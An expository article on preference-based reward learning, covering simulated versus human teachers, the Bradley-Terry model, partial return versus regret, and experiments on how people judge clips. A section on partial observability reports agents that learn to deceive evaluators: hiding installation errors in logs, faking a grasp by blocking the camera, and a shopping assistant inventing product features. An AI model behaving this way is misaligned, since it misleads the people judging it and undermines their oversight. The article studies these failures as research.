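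*Residual Reward Models* shows that slips can do severe damage. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, one version of the standard method succeeded 16% of the time when the teacher swapped 10% of its answers, and 2.3% when it swapped 15%. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded every time. If people made errors like these, the method would be close to useless outside the laboratory.

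### Fifty people per question

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough check on simulated teachers in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained one policy on people's answers, one on a perfect simulated teacher's answers and one on the true reward. They used a version of PEBBLE to train the first two.

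The questions came in ten rounds, one every 20,000 steps, with the last at step 190,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. The researchers used the majority answer and discarded pairs where it was "cannot tell". They picked 100 of the remaining pairs at random to train the reward model, so each policy learned from a total of 1,000 comparisons. Training continued to step 500,000 without more questions. The answers, about 280,000 of them, came from 2,033 people in 46 countries. These people were recruited through an anonymous crowdsourcing platform and only had to be able to read English, so nobody knows how many had a technical background.

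The table shows each policy's score as a fraction of the score that the policy trained on the true reward earned at the same stage. A value of 1 means that training on the answers worked as well as training on the true reward.

| Stage of training | Teacher | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round only | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Program | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
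| Up to the last round (steps 0 to 190,000) | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Program | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round (steps 190,000 to 500,000) | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first-round figures are the cleanest comparison because people and the program judged the same clips. People's answers gave better results on all three tasks. Despite the 1.01 for running, the robot couldn't run yet, and after so little practice neither could the policy trained on the true reward. The robot was mostly flailing at this point, and people often called a tie, whereas the program never did. Metcalf and colleagues think these ties made people's answers more useful. Their explanation fits what Lee and colleagues found with simulated ties.

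The people's lead soon disappeared. Over the ten rounds as a whole, the two teachers did almost equally well, and a gap opened only after the last round. On standing, the human-taught policy's average score stayed at about 0.6, while the program-taught one's rose to 0.96. On walking and running, both improved, the program-taught ones by more. The human-taught policies therefore seem to have fallen behind without getting worse, although Metcalf and colleagues describe a drop in their performance. Nobody was answering questions by then, so the difference lay in what the reward models had already learned. The one fitted to people's answers could get the robot roughly into position, but it couldn't guide the last part of the improvement.

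### Why good behaviour is hard to judge

Metcalf and colleagues' explanation is that clips become harder to judge as the robot gets closer to the desired behavior. Anyone can see that a standing robot is doing better than one that has fallen over. But once both robots are standing, the remaining differences are small, and the program can measure them exactly while a person has to spot them in a short video.

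A simulated teacher can base its preferences on differences that a person might miss. *Residual Reward Models* gives the full reward function for the walking task, part of which scores the robot's posture by how upright it is and how high its torso is, with full marks for height from 1.2 metres up. A perfectly upright robot scores 0.954 for posture with its torso at 1.10 metres and 0.988 at 1.15 metres. A perfect simulated teacher judging posture alone would always prefer the higher torso. A person might not notice the five-centimetre difference, or might not think it mattered.

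Other findings from the same study complicate this account. Metcalf and colleagues measured how far the 50 people agreed with one another using Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Taken alone, this suggests that the questions were getting easier, as Metcalf and colleagues say. But on walking and running, ties became more common again in the later rounds, as one would expect if the clips were getting harder to tell apart. On standing, ties kept falling and agreement was high, yet the human-taught policy ended up furthest behind on that task.

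People may have agreed with one another about something other than the score. If most of them took a robot to be standing once it was more or less upright, they would give clear, consistent answers that contained no information about the last few centimetres of height. The study didn't test this, but it checked whether agreement is a good guide to which answers are useful by training policies on only the 100 first-round pairs that people agreed on most. These policies scored 0.55 on standing, against 0.66 with randomly picked pairs, and 0.56 on walking, against 0.87. Running scores were about the same. Picking the pairs with the least agreement was worse still. A researcher who keeps only the unanimous crowdsourced answers may therefore be discarding useful data, perhaps because the obvious cases don't teach the reward model much.

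The study also shows that treating every difference from the simulated teacher as a mistake can be misleading. In the first round, the majority answer differed from the program's on 29% of pairs for standing, 25% for walking and 42% for running. These rates are well above the 10% or 15% of swapped answers that ruined training on the button task, yet people's answers produced better policies than the program's. The tasks and methods differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But many of the disagreements must have been ties where the program picked a winner, and a tie does far less harm than a swapped answer, so random errors are evidently a poor model of how people differ from a reward function.

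### When people disagree with the score

The true reward, which has so far been the standard for judging how well people teach agents, is only somebody's attempt to write down the task. Metcalf and colleagues published a few frames of the policies that people had taught, and in one of them the "walking" robot has both feet off the ground, which means it is running. The true reward would not reflect this, because it is at its maximum for any speed of one metre per second or more.

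In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers judged clips of a robot arm opening a window, with each clip's true total reward displayed above it as a reference for doubtful cases. The paper illustrates a type of comparison in which most of them chose the clip with the lower total, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or roundabout. It gives no overall rate for such choices. Since the volunteers could see the totals, they can't have misread the situation; they wanted something that the reward function left out.

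The usual way of scoring agents counts these choices as errors. This experiment scored agents on whether they opened the window, and the one taught by PEBBLE struggled. The volunteers gave only 400 answers, so their taste shouldn't be blamed for this. PEBBLE also struggled on other tasks in the same set, with success below 60%, when a simulated teacher gave it 500 answers instead of 5,000.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) found a similar pattern when people rated single clips instead of comparing two. The eight participants often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same true reward, and some used four rating classes while others used as many as twelve. Even so, agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. Many individual answers can depart from the true reward without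 much harm to the final policy, at least when the policy is scored on something as basic as whether the robot reaches a target.

### How often do researchers check?

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 45 studies of learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024. They excluded work on language models, purely theoretical papers and papers available only as preprints. Of the 45 studies, 22 tested their method on people other than their own authors, and only nine of those 22 (41%) included non-experts. None described its participants in enough detail to show what sort of people they were.

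The list behind these figures has two small errors, though neither changes the overall finding. One study appears both among those with participants and among those without, so the true share could be exactly half. It also gives 50 as the number of participants for Metcalf and colleagues, but that is the number who judged each pair, not the total. Studies that tested people and reported how many typically had about 20. PEBBLE, the usual baseline, and *B-Pref*, the usual way of testing against it, are both listed as having no outside participants.

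Muslimani and Taylor also tested their own method with sixteen people. Before anyone answers a question, the method trains the reward model on random behavior, all labeled with the lowest possible reward. The participants then taught agents to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart, with 40 or 48 comparisons each for the new method and for PEBBLE. On both tasks, the new method was significantly better in either learning speed or final performance.

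The study found no significant difference between participants with and without a computer science background, which it describes as encouraging for use by non-experts. But twelve of the sixteen worked in AI or machine learning, and only three came from outside computer science. On the pendulum, agents taught by people from outside computer science averaged a score of 328, compared with 642 for the others. With so few people, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, but the study can't rule out a real effect.

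### What does a win over a simulated baseline show?

If a new method beats PEBBLE when a program answers the questions, it learns more from the same number of answers, provided that the answers come from adding up the true reward in each clip. Such tests are useful because a method that can't learn from perfect answers is unlikely to do better with worse ones. Metcalf and colleagues also found that, until the last round of questions, simulated answers gave a good indication of how human-taught policies would do. They conclude that simulated teachers are a reasonable tool for developing methods.

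In the few cases where researchers checked, methods that won with simulated teachers also won with real people. Muslimani and Taylor's method beat or equalled four existing ones in 36 simulated experiments, and then beat PEBBLE with sixteen people. The method in *Residual Reward Models* beat PEBBLE with a simulated teacher and again with five volunteers, and Kharyal and colleagues' method kept its lead over an earlier rating method with eight people. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that its method did better on average with both simulated and human teachers. In all four cases, however, the researchers were testing their own method, and researchers whose methods failed with real people would have had less reason to publish the results.

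There is less reason to trust the size of a method's lead when the answers are simulated. In that last paper, one rival method did far worse with simulated answers than with human ones. A closely related rival, which trained its policy with a different algorithm, did about the same with both. Anyone who saw only the simulated results would have underrated the first rival. The paper concludes that researchers should not treat simulated and human teachers as interchangeable.

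A method's advantage is more doubtful if it appears only near the end of training. By then the agent is already competent, and the program answering in place of people is choosing between nearly equal clips. People in Metcalf and colleagues' study seemed least able to make that kind of judgement. An advantage is also more doubtful if the method needs tens of thousands of answers. One that appears within the first few hundred answers, while the differences between clips are still obvious, is more likely to remain when real people give the answers.

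Simulated teachers also give the standard method an unfair advantage. They add up the reward in each clip and pick the clip with the larger total, and the reward model is based on the assumption that people do roughly the same. The faults that Lee and colleagues introduce alter this sum in various ways, but all their teachers still start from it. If people judge clips by something else, every method that relies on the assumption will look better in simulation than it should, and comparing two such methods won't reveal the problem.

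Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Decomposition and Foresight*. A simulated teacher needs a known reward function, and none exists for a real problem that nobody has solved yet. They built a system that learns from people's own preferences and ran a study with 18 users, comparing human and simulated teachers on how they choose between clips and how the resulting agents behave. The same objection applies to the waiter who wants a robot to clear tables his way. A program could answer for him only if it already contained the reward function he was trying to teach.

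## What must be true of the answers for the objective to be recoverable?

Suppose a user had endless patience and compared every possible pair of clips thousands of times. The program would then know how often each clip beats every other, and it could still be wrong about what the user wants. Researchers call an objective *identifiable* if unlimited answers would pin it down well enough to yield the right behaviour. Whether they would depends on how people arrive at their answers, and the standard method builds in a definite view of that. The view is contained in the Bradley-Terry formula, here with the sum for clip A written out:

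P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

R_A = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_k, a_k)

where s₁ and a₁ are the situation and the action at the first step of clip A, and the clip has k steps. These two lines contain six assumptions about the user.

### One objective, one scale, no circles

The r in the second line is the same function for every question, so the user must have one fixed objective. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual abstraction, in which one option has a stable probability of beating another and any disagreement is noise around it. Suppose an owner wants the table cleared quickly until a glass breaks, and slowly after that. If half the answers come from before the accident, fast and slow clips each win half the time and the best-fitting r gives them equal scores, even though the owner cared about speed throughout. Preference datasets often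 include the time of each answer but rarely the person's state, so this kind of change is hard to detect afterwards.

There is also only one r for everybody, so the program can pool answers from several people only if they all choose in the same way, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out. Pooling can cause errors even when people want the same thing. Suppose two people agree that three clips are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, but differ in reliability, with β = 1 and β = 5. On average, they choose the 2-point clip over the 1-point clip 86% of the time, which the formula turns into a gap of 1.83 points, and the gap between the 1-point and 0-point clips comes out the same. The formula then predicts that they will choose the best clip over the worst 97.5% of the time, but they would do so only 94% of the time. No set of scores fits all three of their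 choice rates, so the program can recover the order of the clips but not the distances between them. A common remedy is to give each person a separate β, but this doesn't help if people want different things, a problem that matters most for language models.

The program assumes that errors depend only on R_B − R_A, the difference in score between the two clips, but they can also depend on how easy the clips are to compare. If two clips are identical except that the robot chips a plate in one of them, hardly anyone will choose wrongly. If one robot is quick and rough with pans and the other is slow and gentle with glasses, many people will hesitate, even if the scores differ by the same amount. The program will infer a large gap from the easy choice and a small gap from the hard one. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses the time a person takes to answer as evidence of the gap, because people tend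 to decide faster when the options differ more in value.

Finally, the owner's preferences must not form a cycle, because each clip gets a single score, like a chess player's rating, and no set of scores can match a cycle. Suppose the owner picks the faster run unless the times differ by less than three seconds, in which case they pick the neater one. Three runs take 10, 12 and 14 seconds, and the slower ones are neater. The owner prefers 12 to 10 and 14 to 12, but also 10 to 14, because four seconds is too long to ignore. The best fit to these three answers gives every run the same score, so the reward reflects none of the owner's three firm preferences.

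### Partial return and regret

R_A covers only what happens inside the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the *partial return* and argue that it is a poor guide to what people prefer. They illustrate this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe but ends too close to the wall to avoid a bad crash. In the second, it starts out almost certain to crash but escapes with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash, while the second includes the penalty for the scrape.

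Their alternative is *regret*, a measure of how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. Let V*(s) be the largest total reward an agent could expect to collect from situation s onwards. If luck plays no part in the task, then

regret = V*(start of clip) − (partial return + V*(end of clip))

which is what the agent could have had, minus what it collected and what it can still get. Suppose that a scrape costs 1 point, a crash costs 100, and safe driving costs nothing:

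| | Car heading for the wall | Car escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| V* at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| V* at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

The regret model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and replaces each sum with minus the regret:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret_A − regret_B))

With partial return, the formula gives the doomed car a 73% chance of winning the comparison, whereas with regret, the car that escapes is practically certain to win.

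When luck does play a part, Knox and colleagues add up a cost for each decision instead:

regret = the sum over all steps of V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

Here Q*(s, a) is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as possible. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 points and returns 1 on average. Buying it adds 1 point of regret whether or not it wins, but a clip in which it wins has a high partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the partial return model as one in which people judge outcomes, and the regret model as one in which they can also judge decisions. In a task where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, two steps straight towards the goal and two steps straight away from it both have a partial return of −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4 respectively.

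The two models agree if both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no luck. Ranking whole runs from a common start nearly meets these conditions. The choice of model begins to matter with the short clips of the 2017 method, which start in different situations.

Judging by regret requires more of users, though, because they have to recognise the best action when they see it. Knox and colleagues concede that people with less expertise are less likely to manage this. Someone who barely knows chess can see that a clip ends with a captured queen, but not whether the capture was a blunder. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can push them towards one or the other. Which model would be more informative can be settled by proof, although it takes measurement to find out which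 better describes real answers.

### What unlimited answers would reveal

Knox and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every pair of clips of a given length appears infinitely often. They call a preference model identifiable if every reward function that best fits this dataset leads to the same best policies as the true reward function, even if its values differ from the true ones.

Regret meets this condition because no clip has a regret below zero, and a clip has zero regret only if every action in it was a best one. The top-ranked clips are therefore those with only best actions, and the program can learn the right behaviour from them. The proof holds for perfect answers and for noisy ones, as long as people prefer the clip with less regret more than half the time.

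If users always choose the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return, their answers cannot always reveal the objective. In one counterexample, an agent can play safe and get 0 points, or take a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The gamble gains half a point on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9 instead, the gamble loses half a point on average, so the agent should play safe. In both cases, the user prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so no number of answers will show which action is best. A user who judged by regret would answer differently in the two cases. With a prize of 11, they would prefer both gambling clips to the safe one, even the clip in which the agent loses. With a prize of 9, they would prefer the safe clip to both gambling clips.

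The problem can arise without luck, as a second counterexample shows. An agent can quit a job immediately and lose 3 points, or finish it in two steps. It should finish if it loses 1 point per step, for a total of 2, and quit if it loses 2 per step, for a total of 4. But a user who sees clips one step long will prefer either working step to quitting in both cases, because the clips are too short to show how the small losses add up. Longer clips don't solve this in general, because Knox and colleagues can build a similar task for any fixed clip length.

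### Why mistakes can help

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains why a user who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. Perfect answers show only which clip is better. If errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they become rarer as the difference in reward between the clips grows, so the error rate shows how much better one clip is. A user with β = 0.1 would choose the winning clip over the safe one 75% of the time if the prize were 11, and 71% of the time if it were 9. With enough answers, the program could tell the two prizes apart and work out whether to gamble.

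However, telling 75% from 71% with any confidence takes several hundred answers to that single question, and a simulated robot in 2017 was trained on only 700 answers in total. The difference is even harder to detect when the user is more careful. At β = 1, the user would choose wrongly about once in 60,000 times with a prize of 11 and once in 8,100 times with a prize of 9, and telling those rates apart would take more answers than anyone will ever collect.

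The errors also have to take the right form. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on the exact structure of the noise, and many other kinds of error carry no such information about size. If a user always knows the better clip but answers at random one time in ten, all three comparisons in the gambling task come out 95% to 5%. If the program fits the plain formula and each pair comes up equally often, it scores the win at about +2.3 points and the loss at about −2.3, whether the true prize is 11 or 9. The gamble then looks exactly as good as playing safe. Allowing for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes the false estimate but can't recover information missing from the answers.

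Asking about gambles directly can reveal sizes without relying on mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between lotteries over whole runs reveal the relative sizes of the runs' total rewards. In the example, the user would choose between the safe result for certain and a coin toss between the win and the loss. This takes one question instead of several hundred, but the user is no longer choosing between two videos.

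### How "reach the goal" becomes "avoid it"

Partial return has another weakness that noise doesn't fix. When two clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both returns by the same amount, so the user's answers and error rates fit the old and new rewards equally well. Yet the change can reverse which behavior is best. For example, if a robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a door five steps away, walking straight there scores −5 and wandering for 20 steps scores −20. If every step's reward is raised by 2 points, the walk scores +5 and the wandering scores +20, so the best policy is never to reach the door.

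This matters for any task that ends when it is done, such as clearing a table. The 2017 program shifts its rewards to an average of zero, so many steps earn a positive reward, and a robot that has found a way to keep collecting those rewards loses them by finishing. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, learning from partial return failed catastrophically on tasks that could end early unless they added a special fix, with both simulated and human answers. Regret doesn't have this weakness, because a shift that changes which actions are best also changes V*, and therefore the answers.

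The problem disappears if every episode has the same length. Over 20 steps, adding 2 points per step gives every policy 40 more points, so their order stays the same. Christiano and colleagues kept their episodes from ending early for a different reason. Stopping an episode when the robot falls over gives the agent a hint about the task that no human provided. They therefore replaced the stop with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, and in the Atari games they didn't tell the agent when a game ended. Knox and colleagues think the widespread use of fixed-length episodes may come partly from this weakness of partial return. Benchmarks with fixed-length episodes can't reveal the weakness, so good results on them are little evidence of how the standard method would do on a task whose episodes vary in length.

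Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur, including any constant added to every step, if the user can compare clips of unequal length, even a single step against nothing at all. An extra 2 points per step then adds 2 to a one-step clip and 6 to a three-step clip, which changes the answers. The standard method loses this information because it shows clips of equal length.

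The shift also matters if people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by total reward. For each step, it then learns the negative of that step's regret, plus a constant. If the constant is zero, every best action scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent that maximises the total still behaves correctly, even though the model of the user is wrong. If the constant is positive, the agent may again have a reason to put off finishing.

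Answers about one-step clips, which are usual in work on language models, also give no information about how much the agent should care about later rewards, because the discount γ only affects rewards from the second step on.

### When the user sees only part of what happened

The program calculates r from the agent's actual situation and actions, but the user answers based on a video. For example, Christiano and colleagues dropped joint torques (turning forces) from the reward because viewers couldn't see them. A penalty on these torques could be 0 or 1,000 without changing any answer.

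A misleading view can do more damage than an incomplete one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators rewarded this until the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a theory. Their user sees observations o instead of the true sequence of situations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and compares expected totals:

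P(o over o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(E[G | o′] − E[G | o])))

G is the true total reward of a run, and E[G | o] is what the user expects it to be after seeing o. The standard method treats these expectations as the true totals, so with unlimited answers it picks the policy that looks best to the user.

Their main example is an agent that installs software while the user reads the log. Installing some drivers earns 1 point. The agent can then stop, or try to install a second package, which earns 10 more points if it works and costs 5 if it fails. It can also switch off error messages, and a hidden failure costs 1 extra point. A log that mentions only the drivers is ambiguous: the agent may have stopped there, or it may have failed and hidden the failure. The average totals depend on how likely the installation is to work and how suspicious the user is of a short log:

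| Agent's choice | 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion: true value | Apparent value | 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion: true value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

With the less suspicious user, the agent learns to hide errors. To that user, this looks a full point better than installing openly, but it is actually half a point worse. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the user overestimates the learned policy by more than they would overestimate the best policy, so the learned policy looks better. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone, because training favours whatever looks good.

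When the user's suspicion is above 5/6, the agent no longer gains by hiding errors. But in the right half of the table the user is so suspicious that stopping, by far the best choice, looks like a hidden failure. The agent learns to attempt a hopeless installation in full view. This is *overjustification*, where an agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Lang and colleagues prove that the standard method can go wrong here only through deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view, that the policy that looks best isn't truly optimal, and that the truly best policy doesn't look optimal.

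The program can sometimes correct for this if it knows what the user believed. Lang and colleagues put the user's beliefs into the formula and tested it with a simulated user in four cases where the standard method had failed. The corrected version found the best policy in three, though they say one of those was luck. In the fourth, shown in the left half of the table, the learned policy still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages are on or off, so the program can learn only the average value of those two outcomes from the answers. A reward function that assigns a very high value to success with the messages off, and a correspondingly low value to success with them on, fits the answers just as well.

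Where no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the user's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals. But someone still has to describe what each user believes after every possible view, and no real person holds a probability for every sequence of events that could have produced a log file.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs by a short list of features that the user cares about. In one of their examples, a reviewer scores computer code on vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One of the four samples contains a vulnerability, but the reviewer misses it. Because the reviewer believes none of the samples is vulnerable, the scores are consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one that would reward an agent for writing them.

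One more sample resolves this if the reviewer notices its flaw. Suppose the reviewer gives plain valid code 4 points and similar code with an obvious vulnerability −6. The weight on vulnerabilities must then be −10, and the program can apply it to flaws that the reviewer overlooks. But the program must know that the reviewer overlooked the flaw in the first sample. Otherwise, it can't explain why two vulnerable samples got very different scores. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features that the user perceives in the examples can be combined to match every run that could occur. The joint torques fail this condition because viewers don't perceive them in any clip. Colouring the joints by load in some of the videos might be enough to meet it. All this is theoretical, and Lang and Forré assume that the user can give exact scores instead of just choosing between two options.

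Users may also rate advice before they can see its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings that a language model, playing the customer, gave right after receiving advice. Satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, because the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the simulated customer saw a likely outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, both satisfaction and real value rose. The assistant could influence what the customer expected but not the simulated outcome, so raising false hopes did not improve its ratings.

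More capable agents still have this problem. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) studied agents whose raters didn't see everything the agents did. The underlying models already showed some deception on two of the three tasks, role-playing and online shopping. Further training for task success raised the deception rate to nearly 100% on all three, and the paper's method reduced it to nearly zero.

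The program may also see less than the person judging it. A kitchen robot's camera may show the same closed dishwasher whether it is full or empty, while the owner, who loaded it, knows which it is and judges the robot's next move accordingly. A reward model that uses only the current image has to give both cases the same score. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a program that instead estimates the hidden situation from everything it has observed so far. Their bound on the error in the learned reward has one part that shrinks as people make more comparisons and another, due to the program's faulty model of what it can't see, that does not.

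## Do people answer the way the method assumes?

Partial return and regret predict different preferences for some pairs of clips, so researchers can show people those pairs and count which clips they choose. Calculating the predictions requires knowing each person's reward function, so Knox and colleagues supplied one. They taught paid online workers a simple driving game, with every gain and loss stated in dollars, and had them choose between pairs of short drives.

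### Fifty people and a delivery van

The player steers a van around a ten-by-ten grid. A move costs $1 on plain road and $2 on brick. A coin on the road gives $1 back each time the van drives over it, and a roadblock costs $1 more. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, which earns $50, or hits a sheep, which loses $50.

Suppose the van is six moves from its destination. In clip A, it makes three moves straight towards the destination. In clip B, it moves one cell the wrong way onto a coin, goes back, and drives onto the coin again. Clip A costs $3 and clip B costs $1, so under partial return, B has an 88% chance of being preferred. But after clip A the van can still finish with $45, the best total available from the start, while after clip B it can finish with at most $43. Under regret, A therefore has an 88% chance of being preferred.

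Participants played practice rounds and then judged 40 to 50 pairs each. Knox and colleagues dropped anyone who did badly on a quiz about the game or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

Regret described these answers better. Among pairs with the same difference in score, people still tended to choose the clip that left the van better placed (a rank correlation of about 0.3), which should have made no difference under partial return. Cross-entropy loss, a measure of overall fit, is 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. Partial return reduced it to 0.62 and regret to 0.57, which means that partial return typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 54%, and regret about 57%. Neither figure is impressive, but some of the loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 whatever the model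 predicts.

The two assumptions also led to different driving. Knox and colleagues split the answers into batches of various sizes, fitted a reward function to each batch under each assumption, and worked out the best policy for each reward function. With batches of about 18 to 91 answers, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With batches of 181 or more, both always led to near-optimal driving, and regret nearly always did slightly better. The researchers had collected a second set of pairs only to improve partial return's results, and without those pairs its policies did worse than driving at random.

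The game was also meant to be a hard test of the regret model, since bad driving is easy to spot in it but the best route often isn't. That makes the result more convincing. But the reward function had only six unknown weights. To calculate regret, a program has to know the best possible behaviour under every reward function it considers, which Knox and colleagues approximated with a set of ready-made policies. This calculation is manageable on a grid but much harder for a robot whose reward function is a neural network, which is probably one reason the standard method still adds up rewards.

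### When the program reads regret as reward

If a program assumes that people answer based on partial return, but they actually answer based on regret, it learns scores for how good each decision is. In the van game, a move towards the destination scores about 0 and a move away scores about −2. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when an agent trains on these scores as if they were rewards.

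This can help the agent learn. A true reward function may give the van the same −$1 for every step, good or bad, so the agent has to find by trial and error which steps lead to the $50. A verdict already reflects a step's consequences. In 100 small simulated tasks, agents learned faster from verdicts fitted to simulated answers than from the true reward. The paper suggests that this may be why the standard method works so well despite describing people poorly.

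The fitted scores of the best moves may not be exactly 0, and the agent can then behave badly. If driving once round a block scores +0.1 in total, an agent that maximises its total score will circle the block for ever and never deliver anything. If every possible loop has a negative total, the agent will hurry to end the task, even when it should keep going.

To see how often this matters, the researchers compared two ways of using the same fitted scores in 1,080 runs. One agent treated the scores as rewards and maximised their total, while the other took the highest-scoring action in each situation, as TAMER did. Their performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. In the other two, both agents were near-optimal. So the misreading made no difference to performance about 93% of the time, at least on small grids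 with simulated answers.

One remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the task with dummy steps that always earn 0, which gives the program a rough zero point. This brought the scores of the best actions closer to 0 but not all the way, and according to the paper, agents still often acquire an arbitrary tendency to finish or to avoid finishing. Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, but only if people answer by regret. If they answer by partial return, an agent that takes the highest-scoring action will go for the nearest coin and ignore what comes after.

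### Changing the people

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the program's formula, instead of looking for a better formula as researchers usually do. They wanted to change how people expressed their objective without changing the objective itself. In each experiment, they steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, while a control group judged clips in the ordinary way.

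In the first experiment, the screen showed each clip's score or its regret, which participants knew as "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use these numbers. The second experiment trained people on a rule by teaching them to calculate the relevant quantity. They practised on 18 pairs, mostly with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs from a map they had not seen in practice. The third experiment changed only the question. Researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They chose these wordings by voting among themselves.

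The table gives the percentage of answers that each rule predicted correctly, first for the control group and then for the group steered towards that rule.

| Experiment | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39 (partial return), 43 (regret), 42 (control) | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
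| Reworded question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Regret predicted more answers than partial return in all four control groups, which supports the 2022 finding. Showing people the numbers had a large effect in both directions, though some of it may be because the groups in that experiment judged different pairs of clips. Showing the numbers is no use in practice, because a program that could display the true score wouldn't need people's answers.

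Training worked in the game people had trained on. To be useful, it has to carry over to a task whose reward function the trainers don't know, so the researchers taught another 30 people the van game, then had them judge clips from a new game with a spaceship instead of a van and different rewards. People who had learned partial return applied it even more consistently in the new game, but those who had learned regret answered no differently from the control group.

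Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, because working out regret is laborious and these participants also had a second game to learn. In a survey afterwards, these participants reported finding it harder to focus than the partial-return group did, 2.4 against 1.2 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). They also rated themselves worse at the calculation, 4.6 against 6.0 out of 7. The second difference seems more informative, since 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale. There was also little room for improvement, since the control group already matched regret 73% of the time and no group in any of these experiments got above 76%.

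Rewording the question had a modest effect for partial return and no detectable effect for regret. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random exit, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would judge by where the van ended up, luck included. The answers instead shifted significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

### Should users adapt to the algorithm?

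There is a reasonable case for influencing how people answer, since every way of asking does so and the designer may as well choose the influence. The 2017 contractors were told to judge only what happened within a clip, which already pushes people towards partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that even a perfect description of how people answer might be too complicated to learn from, so simpler answers could be worth having. They also argue that their methods did more than teach people about the game, because each group's answers fitted its own rule best. If people had only learned more about the game, one group's answers should have fitted both rules best.

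The training experiment gives the strongest reason for doubt. People trained on partial return followed the program's assumption much more closely than the control group did, yet the program learned worse reward functions from their answers. The researchers attribute this to the weaknesses of partial return. Even answers that fit partial return perfectly lack the information it leaves out.

People taught to choose by partial return said they agreed with their rule less often than people taught regret did, averaging 4.2 out of 7 against 6.3. A user who picks the clip with the higher score but prefers the other one is no longer telling the program what they want.

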